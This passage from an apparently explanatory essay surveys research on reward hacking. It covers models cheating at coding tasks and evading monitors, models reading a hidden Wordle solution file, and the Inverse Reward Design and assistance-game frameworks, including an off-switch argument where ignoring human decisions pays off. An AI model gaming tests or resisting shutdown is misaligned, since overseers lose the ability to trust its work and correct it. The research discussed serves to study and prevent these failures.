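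Khursheed and colleagues first trained other copies of the model to follow a set of written rules, including one against gaming evaluations. These copies still learned to cheat at programming, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the rules. Automatic monitors also caught a smaller share of their hacks. But on the short writing tasks, they continued to cheat less than the original model did after the same training. So the rules still had some influence on tasks unlike the ones where the copies had learned to cheat.

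These experiments used different models and measured different things, so they don't establish how far the effect usually spreads. They do show that the spread depends on more than the reward, because inoculation prompting reduces the wider misbehaviour without changing the reward. Researchers could not have discovered this with traffic controllers, which aren't given instructions.

### What has each starting point produced?

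Research on existing systems has mostly produced ways to find and close particular loopholes. Besides the checks on hand-written rewards for cars and robots, there are now similar checks for learned rewards. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs of answers, many about law, policy or compliance. Each pair has one sound answer and one with a fault such as invented authority, missing reasoning or flattery. When a reward model prefers the faulty answer, researchers can look for the internal patterns behind the mistake and edit the final scoring step to ignore those patterns, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

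Making tests harder to exploit also helps. In one experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played the word game Wordle on a computer that also held a file containing the solution. The researchers hid the file at six levels of difficulty, from easy to find to encrypted and buried among many folders, and ran each model 30 times per level. The average rate of cheating fell steadily as the file became harder to reach. Two of the models cheated every time at the easiest level and never at any other. A more capable agent, however, might find the harder files easy to reach too.

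Methods have carried over as well as findings. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of how language models learn from rewards, recommends detecting misalignment by looking for unusual behaviour, and cites Pan's work on narrow systems. But Pan's own detectors did little better than chance on some tasks, so it is clearer that the idea has carried over than that it works.

Researchers with general agents in mind have more often asked how a system should behave if its objective is probably wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating the reward a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on dirt and grass, so her reward does not mention lava. When the robot encounters lava,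 it should infer nothing from this omission about whether lava is safe.

To do this, the robot considers many possible true rewards. For each one, it estimates how likely Alice would have been to write the reward she did:

probability of the written reward ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the training environment)

Here the training environment is the map of dirt and grass that Alice designed the reward for, and β measures how good the robot thinks she is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer which true rewards could explain the one she wrote. A true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would lead to the same behaviour on a map without lava, so Alice's choice is not evidence for one over the other. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava, though it is fairly sure about grass.

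It also has to plan cautiously. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, the route through the lava takes 5 steps and the detour takes 9. To the robot, crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 points. On average, the short route scores −5 and the detour −9, so a robot that maximizes its average score walks into the lava. In the worst case, the short route scores −15, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning for this reason.

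In the simulations, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when Alice had given it no way to recognise lava and it had only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. The sorting also broke the simple relationship between the raw measurements and the reward, which made inference harder for the cautious robot.

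The method has serious limits. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. The method also assumes that Alice's mistakes aren't systematic, and that the possibilities the robot considers include something close to her true reward. The simulated worlds were small enough for the robot to work out complete plans, which would be much harder in a real city.

### Assistance games

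Several of the same researchers, including Russell and Dragan, had already proposed a more general approach, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and others often call assistance games. A person and a machine act together, and both succeed only to the extent that the person gets what they want. The person has some knowledge of what that is, but the machine starts out uncertain and has to learn it from what the person does. Russell preferred this kind of machine to one with a fixed objective.

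An example shows why such a machine might let people switch it off. Suppose it thinks its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 points to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Carrying out the plan is worth 2 points on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine lets the person decide, and the person always stops bad plans and allows good ones, the average rises to 6, so the machine gains by leaving the off switch alone. It would gain nothing if it were already certain that the plan was good.

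The argument depends on the person's judgement. If the person makes the wrong decision 40 percent of the time, letting them decide is worth only 2 points, the same as going ahead without asking. If they are wrong more often than that, the machine does better by ignoring them. Someone supervising work they don't understand might well be wrong that often, and that is when people would most want to keep control.

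### Which of these methods do developers use?

Developers now routinely use rewards learned from human feedback, partly, Dragan says, because they realised that writing a good reward by hand is too hard. But most of the uncertainty about the reward has been lost. She said in a 2024 talk that training from human feedback settles on a single estimate of the reward, and that keeping a full range of possibilities would be better. That would stop a model from concluding that more of something must be better because a little is good, but it would not help if the feedback was consistently biased, since the model would then become confident of the wrong reward.

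Some products behave a little like the machine in an assistance game. For example, ChatGPT's dots ask the user to confirm each payment. But this rule applies no matter how sure the agent is of what the user wants, so it needs no estimate of uncertainty. That makes it easier to test, but it protects the user only in situations the designers thought of.

Ideas about uncertain objectives have been useful in narrow systems too. The program that He and Dragan built for designers of self-driving cars works on the same principle as Inverse Reward Design. The approach suits an engineer who is still revising the objective, and it avoids some of the excessive caution because the program can query the designer about unfamiliar cases.

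General models can also supply knowledge that a narrow system lacks. A cleaning robot with no common sense could describe the room to a language model and ask whether to leave a house of cards standing. Its makers would not have to list every object that people might want to keep, though they would still have to train the robot to act on the answer.
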